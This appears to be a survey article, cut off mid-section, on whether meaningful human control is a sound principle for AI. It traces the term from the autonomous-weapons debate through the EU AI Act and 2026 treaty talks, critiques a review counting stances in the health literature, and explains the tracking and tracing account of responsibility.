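# Is meaningful human control a sound guiding principle for AI? The positions in the research literature

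## What meaningful human control means and what the principle demands

Meaningful human control is the idea that people, not computers, should stay in control of morally important decisions and so remain responsible for them. It began as a demand about weapons that choose their own targets. Researchers now apply it to self-driving cars, to software that recommends diagnoses and treatments, and to AI in general.

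Human control is meaningful when people have enough information, time and authority over an automated system to be answerable for what it does. A doctor has this kind of control if she can see why a program suggests a drug, has time to think it over and is free to refuse it, but probably not if she must click "accept" on a suggestion every few seconds. The principle of meaningful human control is that AI should make morally important decisions only under this kind of control. Zgonnikov and Siebert give much the same norm in *Meaningful human control*, a short reference entry, where they write that artificial systems should not make morally consequential decisions without control by responsible humans.

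### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that it would be "only a small technical step" from an aircraft that reports a target to its supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data. The ministry added that such an attack would be legal if the system properly assessed the requirements of the laws of war. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on the control of weapons, compared the two statements in April 2013. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that a human would set some parameters of even a fully autonomous weapon's mission. If that counted as human control, the minister's promise would not rule out any weapon.

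So Article 36 qualified "human control" and asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object as a target, and the aims and likely effects of the attack. Second, a human must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

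Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memorandum for diplomats from November 2013, gives the fullest illustration. It describes a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and has no other information. The weapon cannot fire without this person, but the person decides nothing and could be replaced by a wire from the light to the trigger.

Three years later Article 36 (2016) reduced the case to two premises, that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that pressing a button without understanding is not substantive control. "Meaningful" sets the required level of control somewhere above pressing a button without understanding. Article 36 acknowledged that it had not said exactly where, and replied to critics of the word that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would have left the same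 gap. It did say that control depends on, among other things, predictable technology, accurate information and some chance to intervene in time. It also claimed that, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is under less control, because more can happen that the commander did not foresee.

Article 36 insisted on control over *individual* attacks for a legal reason. The laws of war assign certain judgements to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Article 36 feared that a whole operation by a machine moving from target to target would come to count as one attack, needing only a single approval. Others soon dropped the word "individual". The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) noted in 2014 that some speakers meant control over weapon systems and others meant control over a weapon's critical functions. Human Rights Watch (2016)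 used "meaningful human control" to mean control over the selection and engagement of targets.

States took up the phrase "meaningful human control" more readily than the call for a ban on autonomous weapons. According to Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, this was partly because the phrase leaves room for some autonomy in weapons, people without technical training can understand it, and it lets delegates avoid the old dispute over what "autonomy" means. The same features made it easy to apply in other fields. Their handbook applies it to the military, automated driving, recommender and decision-support systems, and robots in surgery and nursing, because all of these raise the question of what role people should keep in automated systems. Zgonnikov and Siebert note that much of this later work relies on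 a philosophical account with two conditions: tracking, which ties a system's behaviour to human reasons, and tracing, which ties it to a human who understands the system. In medicine, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, hold that hospitals should use AI strictly under meaningful human control, by which they mean more than a technical check on the program's output.

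### The terms of the debate

Writers on automation often describe a person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person *in the loop* approves each action, like the operator of a remotely piloted drone who decides on every strike. A person *on the loop* watches and can intervene, like the safety driver in a self-driving test car who can take the wheel. When people are *off the loop*, the system acts without them, like a weapon that finds and attacks targets with no one watching once a soldier has activated it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) cautions that the user of a weapon that selects its own targets may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

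These positions describe where a person stands and not how much the person controls. The button-presser is in the loop for every single shot.

*Override* is a person's power to stop, change or reverse what the system is doing, as when a nurse cancels a dose that an automatic pump has set. *Control in advance* is control that people exercise before the system acts, by choosing its task, limits and conditions of use. Article 36's example is the sensor-fused shell. A commander positions the search area shortly before launch. The shell then hits the first object in the area whose heat signature, for example, matches its programmed target, and the commander can no longer influence which object that is. Any control comes from the target description, the size of the area and the short flight time. This control can fail, since a tractor or a school bus also has a warm engine. Ekelhof, writing for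 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2018), observed that discussions of meaningful human control usually look narrowly at the operator and the weapon during its use, which tends to leave out control in advance.

A *responsibility gap* arises when an automated system causes harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Suppose a program misreads a scan and the patient dies, and neither the doctor nor the developers could have foreseen the error. Real cases are rarely that clear-cut. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, when it did not brake in time and the operator did not step in. Only the operator faced legal liability, according to Abbink and colleagues, although the US transport safety board named the company's weak safety culture as a key cause. Somebody answered for the death, but it is debatable whether the right people did. Abbink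 and colleagues add that the law cannot simply declare a person to be in control to have someone to blame, because the person must have been in control by some independent test.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, as when a radiologist calls a scan clear because the software marked it clear. Because of this bias, a person can have every formal power over a system but seldom use it.

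The last term, *beneficence*, comes from medical ethics and is the principle that requires acting for the patient's good. Omeljančiuk and colleagues start from a very similar view, that medicine exists for the good of the ill person, and conclude that the clinician must keep the authority to override the machine. But if a machine would look after the patient better than the clinician, acting for the patient's good seems to count in favour of letting the machine act. Abbink and colleagues mention a more general version of this idea, a possible *duty* to replace human operators wherever machines protect people's interests better.

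### Asking whether control ought to be required

What meaningful human control means, whether a given system meets it, and whether anyone should require it are separate questions that are easily confused. Suppose a ventilator program adjusts a patient's breathing faster than any nurse can follow. Two doctors may agree on what meaningful human control is and, after looking at the screens, alarms and staffing, agree that the nurse doesn't have it. They can still disagree about whether the hospital should use the program, because one thinks a person must answer for every such decision and the other thinks the patient's survival matters more. A sharper definition would not settle this disagreement. Evidence about how well nurses and machines perform would help, but it could not establish how much it matters to have a person who is answerable.

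Whether the principle is sound depends on what ought to be required, which the word "meaningful" can obscure. If it means "as much control as there ought to be", then the claim that AI should be under meaningful human control is true by definition. Article 36's list of possible substitutes for the word, which includes "sufficient" and "necessary", invites this reading. Abbink and colleagues also treat the adjective as normative, but they tie it to the kind of control that existing law typically requires before it assigns duties and responsibility. This leaves the principle open to challenge, because one can accept that a system lacks meaningful human control and still ask whether that is bad. Abbink and colleagues also warn against overrating control, and point out that a self-driving car cannot drive drunk.

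A similar mistake in the other direction is to reject the test solely because operators rarely manage to control some system. That evidence shows that the system fails the test, and the proper response might be to redesign the system or keep it out of use.

The principle covers only morally important decisions, so it does not require human control over a spam filter. Nor does it require a person in the loop for each action, though authors disagree about how far control exercised in advance can be enough. Its central demand is for someone who can properly answer for the decision. It does not assume that the person is more accurate than the machine, and the demand could still apply where the machine makes fewer mistakes.

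### The position in law and diplomacy at the end of 2026

The closest thing to the principle in general AI law is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "human oversight" of high-risk systems. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them in operation, with measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The overseer should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists as a key requirement. The text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces adds that the overseer must be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse it, and halt the system safely with a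 "stop" button or something similar.

A person who only watched for a light would not meet this standard. But Article 14 differs from the principle in that it aims to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so under it an answerable human is a means to safety rather than an end. It also relies mainly on the provider, who must make oversight possible. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on the provider does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Warning a tired overseer about the bias costs less than reducing her caseload.

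The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment, credit assessment or law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Medical devices belong to that later group, so much clinical AI will not be under a legal duty of human oversight under the Act until then.

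Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no protocol deals with them specifically. After three years of work, a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding. Its drafts did not simply adopt Article 36's phrase. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records a delegation calling for a ban on systems that do not allow for "meaningful human control or CAHJC", short for context-appropriate human judgement and control.

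The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, but the proposal failed. The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

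That majority has less influence than it seems to. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the text, and that the convention decides by consensus, so any one country can block whatever the experts propose by 2028.

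## How often authors describe, endorse or criticise the principle

Only one count of researchers' views on the principle seems to exist, and it comes from medicine. In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) collected 42 health-related texts that use the term "meaningful human control" and sorted 168 passages from them by the writer's attitude. In 103 passages (about 61 per cent), the writer took no stance on whether it is a suitable guiding principle. The writer endorsed it in 59 passages (about 35 per cent) and criticised it in 6 (about 4 per cent).

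The reviewers' figures show about ten endorsements of the principle for every criticism, but the way they arrived at these figures makes it doubtful that opinion is so one-sided.

### How the reviewers searched and coded

Hille and colleagues searched five databases: Google Scholar, PubMed, ScienceDirect, Scopus and Web of Science. They looked for texts published by 27 September 2021 that contained the exact phrase "meaningful human control" and a word related to health, medicine or clinics. This gave 583 records. They removed duplicates, texts they could not access and texts in languages other than English and German, which left 398. They then kept only texts whose title or abstract showed that they dealt with health, to exclude papers that mention medicine merely as an example. After they also checked that the term occurred in the full text, 39 records remained.

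A second set came from 84 documents that Anna Jobin and colleagues had gathered for a 2019 survey of AI ethics guidelines. Only three of these used the term and were relevant to health. Hille and colleagues report a combined total of 42 after removing one duplicate, although 39 plus three minus one is 41. The discrepancy is too small to affect the shares much. All the texts date from 2016 to 2021, and more than 80 per cent from 2019 or later.

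The reviewers marked every paragraph that mentioned the term and every paragraph under a subheading that contained it. They then asked nine questions about each passage, including who makes control possible, what purpose it serves, who exercises it and when. The ninth was whether the writer approved of meaningful human control as a norm. They coded unanswered questions as "unspecified". At least one other person checked each code, but the article includes no figure for how often the coders disagreed.

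The reviewers give examples of each stance. The affirmative one comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association whose 2017 guidelines recommend measures to "help ensure that there is meaningful human control of weapons systems", including audit trails, clearly identifiable operators, and systems that explain their reasoning to those operators. In a critical example, *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019), Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues wrote that doctors may have to give up such control in some emergencies for the patient's good. For passages that take no stance, the reviewers quote Sundaraj, who wrote in 2020 about English law and diagnostic software whose workings are hidden from its users. Sundaraj mentions "an issue of meaningful human control" and asks why, and to what extent, human control over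 AI is "necessary or desirable" in certain contexts.

### What a descriptive passage can mean

In this sentence, Sundaraj raises an open question that anyone endorsing the principle would need to answer. The sentence hardly describes anything, but the reviewers classed it as descriptive because Sundaraj does not answer the question there.

Other descriptive passages only report facts. Van der Waa and colleagues, who in 2021 studied how people and AI systems might make moral decisions together in medical triage, note that the term "meaningful human control" originated in the debate over lethal autonomous weapons. A supporter or an opponent of the principle could write that. But van der Waa and colleagues do not seem neutral themselves, since they also propose ways to measure such control, for example by whether the joint behaviour of human and machine matches the human's moral values.

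Writers can also take approval of the principle for granted. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), a later engineering paper from outside the review's sample, refers to "a premise that autonomous systems should adhere to MHC-like norms" (MHC stands for meaningful human control) and then works on turning the concept into something industry can use. Few people would do that work for a norm they thought mistaken. Yet many pages of such a paper could discuss technical conditions without stating whether anyone should require them, and a coder who read only one of those pages would have to mark it "unspecified".

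The 103 passages probably contain more unspoken approval than unspoken doubt. Hille and colleagues suggest something similar when they remark that many of the texts treat the concept as relevant to AI in health without explaining what they mean by it. But this is a guess, because the article doesn't print most of the passages, and someone who finds the principle unhelpful may also mention it politely without criticising it.

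The reviewers coded 168 passages for stance and eight other aspects of meaningful human control. Writers revealed their stance at least as often as any other aspect. Stance was "unspecified" in 103 passages, and the figures for the other eight ranged from there up to 161. Only 44 passages gave the principle a purpose, and only 22 addressed when people should exercise control. Since 59 passages endorsed the principle, at least 15 endorsements came with no purpose in the same passage. Some of those writers may have explained the purpose elsewhere, but 28 of the 42 texts contain only one or two paragraphs on meaningful human control.

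A brief endorsement shows that the principle appeals to the writer, and perhaps that the writer expects readers to agree, but it gives no argument that the principle is sound. The reviewers identify a "theoretical gap", meaning that health researchers have not yet worked out the concept.

### Passages, authors and the six critics

The passages are unevenly spread across the texts. If each passage is a paragraph, as the reviewers' method suggests, the 28 short texts contain between 28 and 56 of the 168 passages. The other 14 texts, a third of the total, must then contain at least 112, or two thirds of the passages. That is an average of at least eight per text.

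A few texts can account for many of the passages the reviewers counted. They found 17 passages that mention the tracing condition and 12 that mention the tracking condition, but only 8 of the 42 texts mention these conditions. The stance figures could be similarly concentrated. One long paper might contribute ten affirmative passages, as many as ten separate authors who each approve in a sentence. The article reports stances only by passage, so readers cannot work out what share of authors endorse the principle.

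At least two of the printed examples are about weapons rather than health. The reviewers chose documents for their connection with health but then coded every paragraph that used the term, regardless of its subject. The IEEE passage endorses human control over weapons, which is weak evidence of a view on medicine, since a person can consistently want human control over missiles and be less concerned about a program that adjusts an insulin dose. One of the critical examples, from a 2016 document by the US National Science and Technology Council, has the same problem. It reports that some states have asked whether people exercise meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions, and calls this "an undefined term" in passing, in a sentence that also mentions robot armies.

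Ficuciello and colleagues on the whole support the principle. Most of their discussion of control concerns how surgeons should keep it as robots take over more of the work. They argue that a surgeon supervising a robot that stitches soft tissue has to watch more closely than one supervising a robot that mills bone, because soft tissue moves with breathing and blood flow and is harder to predict. Their remark about emergencies closes a paragraph of the introduction, and when they return to it later they introduce it as one of some "more speculative questions". In their final sentence they ask engineers to take due account of the "ethically motivated requirement of meaningful human control". Hille and colleagues themselves name this paper as one of the few in which the concept is thought through. Two of its authors kept to much the same position in a later chapter, Ficuciello, Hamedani and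 Tamburrini (2024), *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*, where they still adjust the form of control to the task and still see possible tensions with the patient's good.

A coder who labels only the sentence about emergencies can fairly call it critical. But neither of the two critical passages the reviewers quote rejects the principle. One author group accepts the principle but doubts that it always holds, and the other complains that nobody has defined the term. The remaining critical passages may be harsher, but the sample may also contain no outright opponents.

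### Who was likely to be in the sample

The search was biased towards supporters because it found people who use the phrase "meaningful human control", and people who call something "meaningful" tend to think it is worth having. Opponents have less need of the phrase. For example, a surgeon could argue that a robot should close wounds unsupervised because its patients bleed less, without ever mentioning the term.

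Critics of human oversight also often use terms other than "meaningful human control". In a *Lancet* viewpoint that HIFA (2026), an online forum on health information, circulated in June, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human-in-the-loop oversight of medical AI works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". A search for the exact phrase "meaningful human control" could miss their article, and a coder who found it might not know whether to label it as criticism or endorsement of the principle. Doctors who approve the machine's output with a cursory glance are in much the same position as the person Article 36 describes pressing a button, so a supporter of the principle could quote the article as a reason to demand more control.

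Shorter passages are also hard to code. In a 2017 report in the sample, Harvey and colleagues call maintaining meaningful human control "essential" but difficult to translate into requirements or to evaluate in a finished system. They endorse the principle but express a reservation that many critics share. None of the three codes fits people who would support the principle if someone first made it workable.

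The reviewers belong in that missing group. In *Outgrowing the infancy?* (2023), a blog post about the review, Hille, Hummel and Braun say they are positive that the concept can help with AI in health, if people pay attention to how control is made possible, exercised and evaluated. They also warn against "MHC-washing", in which a hospital or developer applies the label to a product that doesn't merit it, a risk the review calls the "labelling gap". A coder could class their own work as affirmative or critical, depending on the paragraph. There is no sign that their sympathy for the concept distorted the results. The two critical examples suggest, if anything, that they were generous to the critics.

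The figures also cover only medicine. The reviewers point out that patients' own preferences are fundamental to medical decisions, and that relatives, nurses and designers all have some part in them. The targets of weapons have no such say. Objections that are natural in one setting may hardly arise in the other, so there is no reason to expect the same proportions in the literature on weapons or self-driving cars. The search also ended in September 2021, when much of what doctors and patients now mean by "AI" was not yet in use. That was more than a year before the release of ChatGPT and well before the European Union adopted its AI Act.

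### Later surveys

No review from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the count, in health or any other field. But several later works cover the same subject, and some include claims about what most people think.

Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2025), in *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, come closest in method. They kept 66 of 1,723 records and gave more weight to the 21 that they rated higher in quality, whereas Hille and colleagues counted passing mentions and developed arguments equally. But Haltaufderheide and colleagues sorted the debate by theme. Their seven themes include "Responsibility and control", which shows that authors discuss control but not how many favour it. The review was published in 2025, but its database search dates from January 2023.

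Even if they had recorded stances, they would probably have missed many of the critics, because the surgical case for letting a robot act without the surgeon's approval is largely about robots that do not exist yet. They excluded papers that deal only with hypothetical machines, such as fully autonomous surgical robots, and used only the relevant parts of papers that discussed both present and future technology. This was sensible for a study of existing practice.

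In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) call meaningful human control a "vital principle" and say that people across fields are generally optimistic about its potential. They give no numbers, but the example they offer next is a criticism by the United States that the concept is subjective and ambiguous. Liu and Xu also want the principle promoted around the world as a universal way to govern AI, so their summary is better read as a supporter's impression than as a finding.

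Other claims of agreement concern something narrower than the principle. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025), the literature has converged on the idea that human control is not enough unless it is meaningful. A sceptic can accept that and still doubt whether anyone should require such control. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a systematic review, reports a "broader consensus in medical informatics" that AI should augment clinical judgement and not replace it, but it cites only one author for this, Bakken, and gives no count. Someone who shares that view could still think that a machine should act alone for a few seconds in an emergency.

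The evidence on weapons consists mostly of remarks about how common the phrase has become. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* says it had become a "mantra" in the literature on autonomous weapons by 2014, and that it gathered momentum at the UN talks in March 2023 among states that wanted treaty restrictions. Those states already favoured limits, so their use of the phrase is poor evidence of what researchers think. The word "mantra" also suggests that the phrase spread partly through repetition.

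It is not known whether criticism now makes up more than 4 per cent of what health researchers write about the principle. Individual papers cannot settle this, because a list of recent titles could be chosen to seem to show a shift in either direction. For example, Omeljančiuk and colleagues endorsed the principle for hospitals in the same year that Abulibdeh and colleagues called human oversight of medical AI largely symbolic.

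## The case from responsibility

The best-developed argument for the principle starts from responsibility. When an automated system hurts someone, somebody should answer for it, and it is unfair to make people answer for something they did not control. People must therefore keep the kind of control over such systems that makes blame fair. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to work out what kind of control that is. Other researchers have since applied their account to surgical robots, smart homes, self-driving cars and military drones. Some philosophers doubt that responsibility requires control at all, but the Delft account builds on a tradition that assumes it does.

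### Why a person in the loop is not enough

A person in the loop can lack control even if she knows far more than Article 36's button-presser. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that the parts of the process she can change may not be the ones that matter most morally. For example, a nurse might be able to pause a drug pump at any time but have no influence over the program that decides which patients get a pump.

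A person's deliberate act can also help cause an outcome that she does not control. The nurse who starts the pump contributes to what follows, but if she freezes in emergencies, or has no way of knowing that the pump can't detect allergic reactions, she does not control it in the sense that matters for blame.

The law makes a similar distinction. Strict liability, under which someone pays for damage whether or not they were at fault, requires only a fairly simple causal link. Criminal law usually also considers the accused's knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that a rule holding commanders responsible for autonomous weapons even when they lacked these could be hard to enforce in court.

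### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Philosophers were asking what kind of control responsibility requires long before anyone built autonomous machines. If genes, upbringing and brain chemistry cause everything a person does, it is hard to see how anyone controls anything. Abbink and colleagues, who include both Delft philosophers, trace meaningful human control partly to this worry. One family of answers is compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have such causes.

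Compatibilism suits the argument about machines because it can allow that a person remains responsible for some decisions she delegates. Compatibilists don't think responsibility requires a special human power to escape the influence of causes. If it did, handing a decision to a machine, which has no such power, might immediately end responsibility for that decision.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their version from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that people are responsible for what they do when they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control has two parts. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, which means that a person acting through it would, in a wide enough range of situations, recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. A man whose fear of open spaces stops him from helping an injured stranger outside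 his door fails this test because he sees the reason to help but can't act on it. Second, the process must be the person's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of how she decides, so she can't blame it for the result. A victim of brainwashing fails this second test even if he responds to reasons quite well, because the reasons are somebody else's.

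Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines by treating an automated system as part of the process through which people decide and act. They support this with work in the philosophy of mind which holds that human thinking takes place partly outside the brain.

This is the boldest step in the account. In an ordinary action, the person whose reasons guide the process is also the person who answers for it. An automated system might respond to the reasons of a legislator or designer while a nurse or driver answers for it. Both objections below rely on the fact that these can be different people.

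### The tracking and tracing conditions

The tracking condition, which is based on responsiveness to reasons, requires that the system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many models, programs or devices stand between a person and the final effect.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and with it a test about what would happen if things were different. Take a soldier who relies on a system to find out whether there are children at a target. The system tracks that fact if both of these statements are true:

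- If children were at the target, the system would report them.
- If no children were there, the system would not report any.

A good record does not prove that a system passes. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It sorted new pictures correctly but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A probabilistic system can still pass, and how reliable it has to be depends on what people use it for.

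The condition requires the system to track facts and to change its behaviour when those facts change what the relevant people have moral reason to do. These people need not include the operator. A car that keeps to the speed limit when its driver is in a hurry responds to the reasons of the legislators who set the limit.

Ownership becomes the tracing condition. Whatever the system does must lead back to somebody with "a proper moral understanding" of it, who may be a designer, an operator or anyone else involved in its design or use. At least one such person must understand, or be in a position to understand, two things:

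- what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world;
- that other people may legitimately blame or praise them for those effects, given their role.

The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the military will take responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. The necessary understanding is spread across the organisation and no individual has enough of it, so the weapon does not meet the condition.

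*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the account to scientific research and counts a system as controlled as long as both conditions hold for some of the many people involved. The 2018 paper calls each condition necessary but never formally claims that the two together are sufficient, though its examples treat a system that meets both as controlled.

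### Two drug pumps

The conditions are easier to tell apart in a single example, such as a hospital that uses automatic pumps to give patients an opioid after surgery. Opioids relieve pain but can slow breathing, sometimes fatally.

One pump adapts the dose, giving more of the drug when the pain gets worse and less when breathing slows, and keeping patients more alert during family visits if they have asked for that. In tests on many kinds of patient, the dose changes whenever one of these reasons changes, so the adaptive pump passes tracking. The engineers know that it cannot detect dangerous interactions with other drugs, but they think the hospital is responsible for every dose. The doctors and nurses accept that responsibility, but their training never mentioned interactions, and they assume that the pump checks for them. The adaptive pump therefore fails tracing for the same reason as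 the weapon, from the day the hospital installs it, even if no patient is ever harmed.

On a literal reading, the engineers might meet the condition, because they are surely "in a position to understand" that people will blame them if they keep quiet about a known limit. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judge that the programmers in a parallel case fail it, so they seem to want someone who actually accepts responsibility, not just someone who could have worked out that it was theirs.

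The other pump gives the same dose every hour. An anaesthetist sets it for the night on a ward where nobody will check on the patient until morning. She knows that the pump will carry on if the patient's breathing slows, and that everyone will blame her if it does. The fixed-rate pump meets the tracing condition because she understands both the machine and her position. It fails the tracking condition because slower breathing would give her an overwhelming reason to stop the drug, and the pump would keep going. A nurse who checked on the patient every few minutes could correct this failure without any change to the pump, since the "system" in this account includes the people and equipment around the machine.

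If the patient dies, most people would blame the anaesthetist, and with good reason, because she knowingly left the fixed-rate pump running with nobody watching. So there is no responsibility gap, even though tracking has failed. This suggests that tracking matters more for keeping the patient alive than for determining who is responsible for the death.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They conclude that the weapon meets both conditions because it responds to the reasons of the person who deploys it, even though those reasons are bad. By the same logic, the anaesthetist with the fixed-rate pump would meet the tracking condition if she did not care whether her patient lived. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept such results. In their view, a system can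 be under meaningful human control and still serve wicked ends, and the commander is plainly guilty precisely because she was in control.

### Control without an override at every moment

Neither condition requires a stop button. The idea of tracing comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, that person would be responsible instead.

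Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to airliners with automatic collision avoidance. In a split-second emergency, pilots leave the manoeuvre to the system by default, though they can overrule it, for instance when the other aircraft's pilot has obviously overruled the system there. Much of a pilot's responsibility therefore comes before the emergency. She has to check, or have others check, that the cockpit will let her do what she ought to do. If she skips the check and is then locked into a collision, she is to blame. If she checked properly but an engineer or inspector failed to do their part, they are responsible instead. Designers must therefore build systems that users can check.

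A doctor could bring the adaptive pump under control in the same way. She would have to learn about the problem with drug interactions, accept that she will answer for the doses, set a maximum dose, and use the pump only for patients who take no other medicines that could be dangerous with the opioid. The pump might then cut a dose faster than anyone could react, with nobody watching, and still meet both conditions.

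People can also change the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that cannot drive safely around cyclists may be under meaningful human control on a road where cyclists have a separate lane.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, who hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They agree instead with Roorda, who argued that an autonomous weapon can be under sufficient control with no operator present at the moment of attack, if commanders followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's beforehand. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law on the particular battlefield, whether the enemy could tamper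 with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A procedure can require the general to consider all this without ensuring that she is able to.

They mostly agreed with the critics about the weapons of 2018, writing that a robot able to start an attack unsupervised in an unpredictable environment would not be under meaningful human control. They left open whether better technology, better institutions and tighter limits on use could change that.

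### Four properties for designers

An engineer can't do much with an instruction to track the relevant moral reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, including van den Hoven, tried to make the two conditions usable in *Meaningful human control*, a longer paper than the reference entry of the same title by Zgonnikov and Siebert. They derived four properties from the conditions, but only loosely, by brainstorming towards a known goal and sorting the ideas by theme. They illustrate the properties with two invented products, a car that drives itself while its driver supervises and software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

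They want each system to have an explicit "moral operational design domain" and to stay inside it. Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which a self-driving system works. The moral version would also specify what the system *ought* to do, as well as what it *can* do. A hammer, for example, can injure someone, but it is meant for driving nails. For the car, the domain might include avoiding accidents, saving time and giving older people more independence. The group concede that the domain's boundaries will remain blurred, because people disagree about morality and much of it cannot be measured. They conclude that people, not the AI, must decide when to go outside those boundaries.

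The people and the AI also need compatible representations of the task and of each other. If the driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software leaves the steering to the driver, nobody is steering. In hiring, applicants, employers and software may all use different definitions of "competence", especially where it includes soft skills such as creativity.

The third property concerns what people are able and allowed to do. Adapting a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require that

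ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

No one should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they can control. A car that warns its driver at the last second breaks this rule, even if she has full formal authority over it. So does a hiring process in which the manager has the final say but just approves the software's list.

Finally, the system's actions need explicit links to the people behind them. A forward link means that whoever makes a morally significant choice about a system's design or use knows at the time that they are responsible for it. A backward link means that, after any outcome, others can readily identify the decisions that led to it. This requires records, and the group acknowledge that it probably demands more than the original tracing condition did. In the case of the adaptive pump, the forward link would have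 made the engineers think about their own part before they sold it. The backward link would not have helped, because even perfect records would only confirm that nobody had both understood the pump and accepted responsibility for it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all four may still fall short. Each property is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Their paper does not test whether systems with these properties work better. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) moves towards measurement by comparing drivers' behaviour in partly automated cars with how much control they feel they have. But feeling in control is weak evidence for tracing, since the person at Article 36's button might feel it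 too.

The group call meaningful human control "necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI". It is not sufficient because people who are fully in control can still design or use a system unethically, and because control does not by itself protect human rights or the environment. Pointing to a well-controlled system that does harm is therefore a weak objection to their position.

The word "necessary" is harder to defend. The group argues that ethical design must preserve human responsibility and that meaningful human control is the way to preserve it. Someone who thinks that another good, such as a patient's survival, can sometimes outweigh having a person who is answerable will not accept this argument, and the four properties are not meant to persuade them.

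### Which reasons, and whose

Herman Veluwenkamp, a philosopher who also worked on the four properties, argued in 2022 that the literature on tracking confuses two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain, her belief helps to motivate her, but she has no normative reason to take it if the day is going to stay dry. Researchers who apply the tracking condition often write as if a system should follow people's intentions and plans, which concern motivation.

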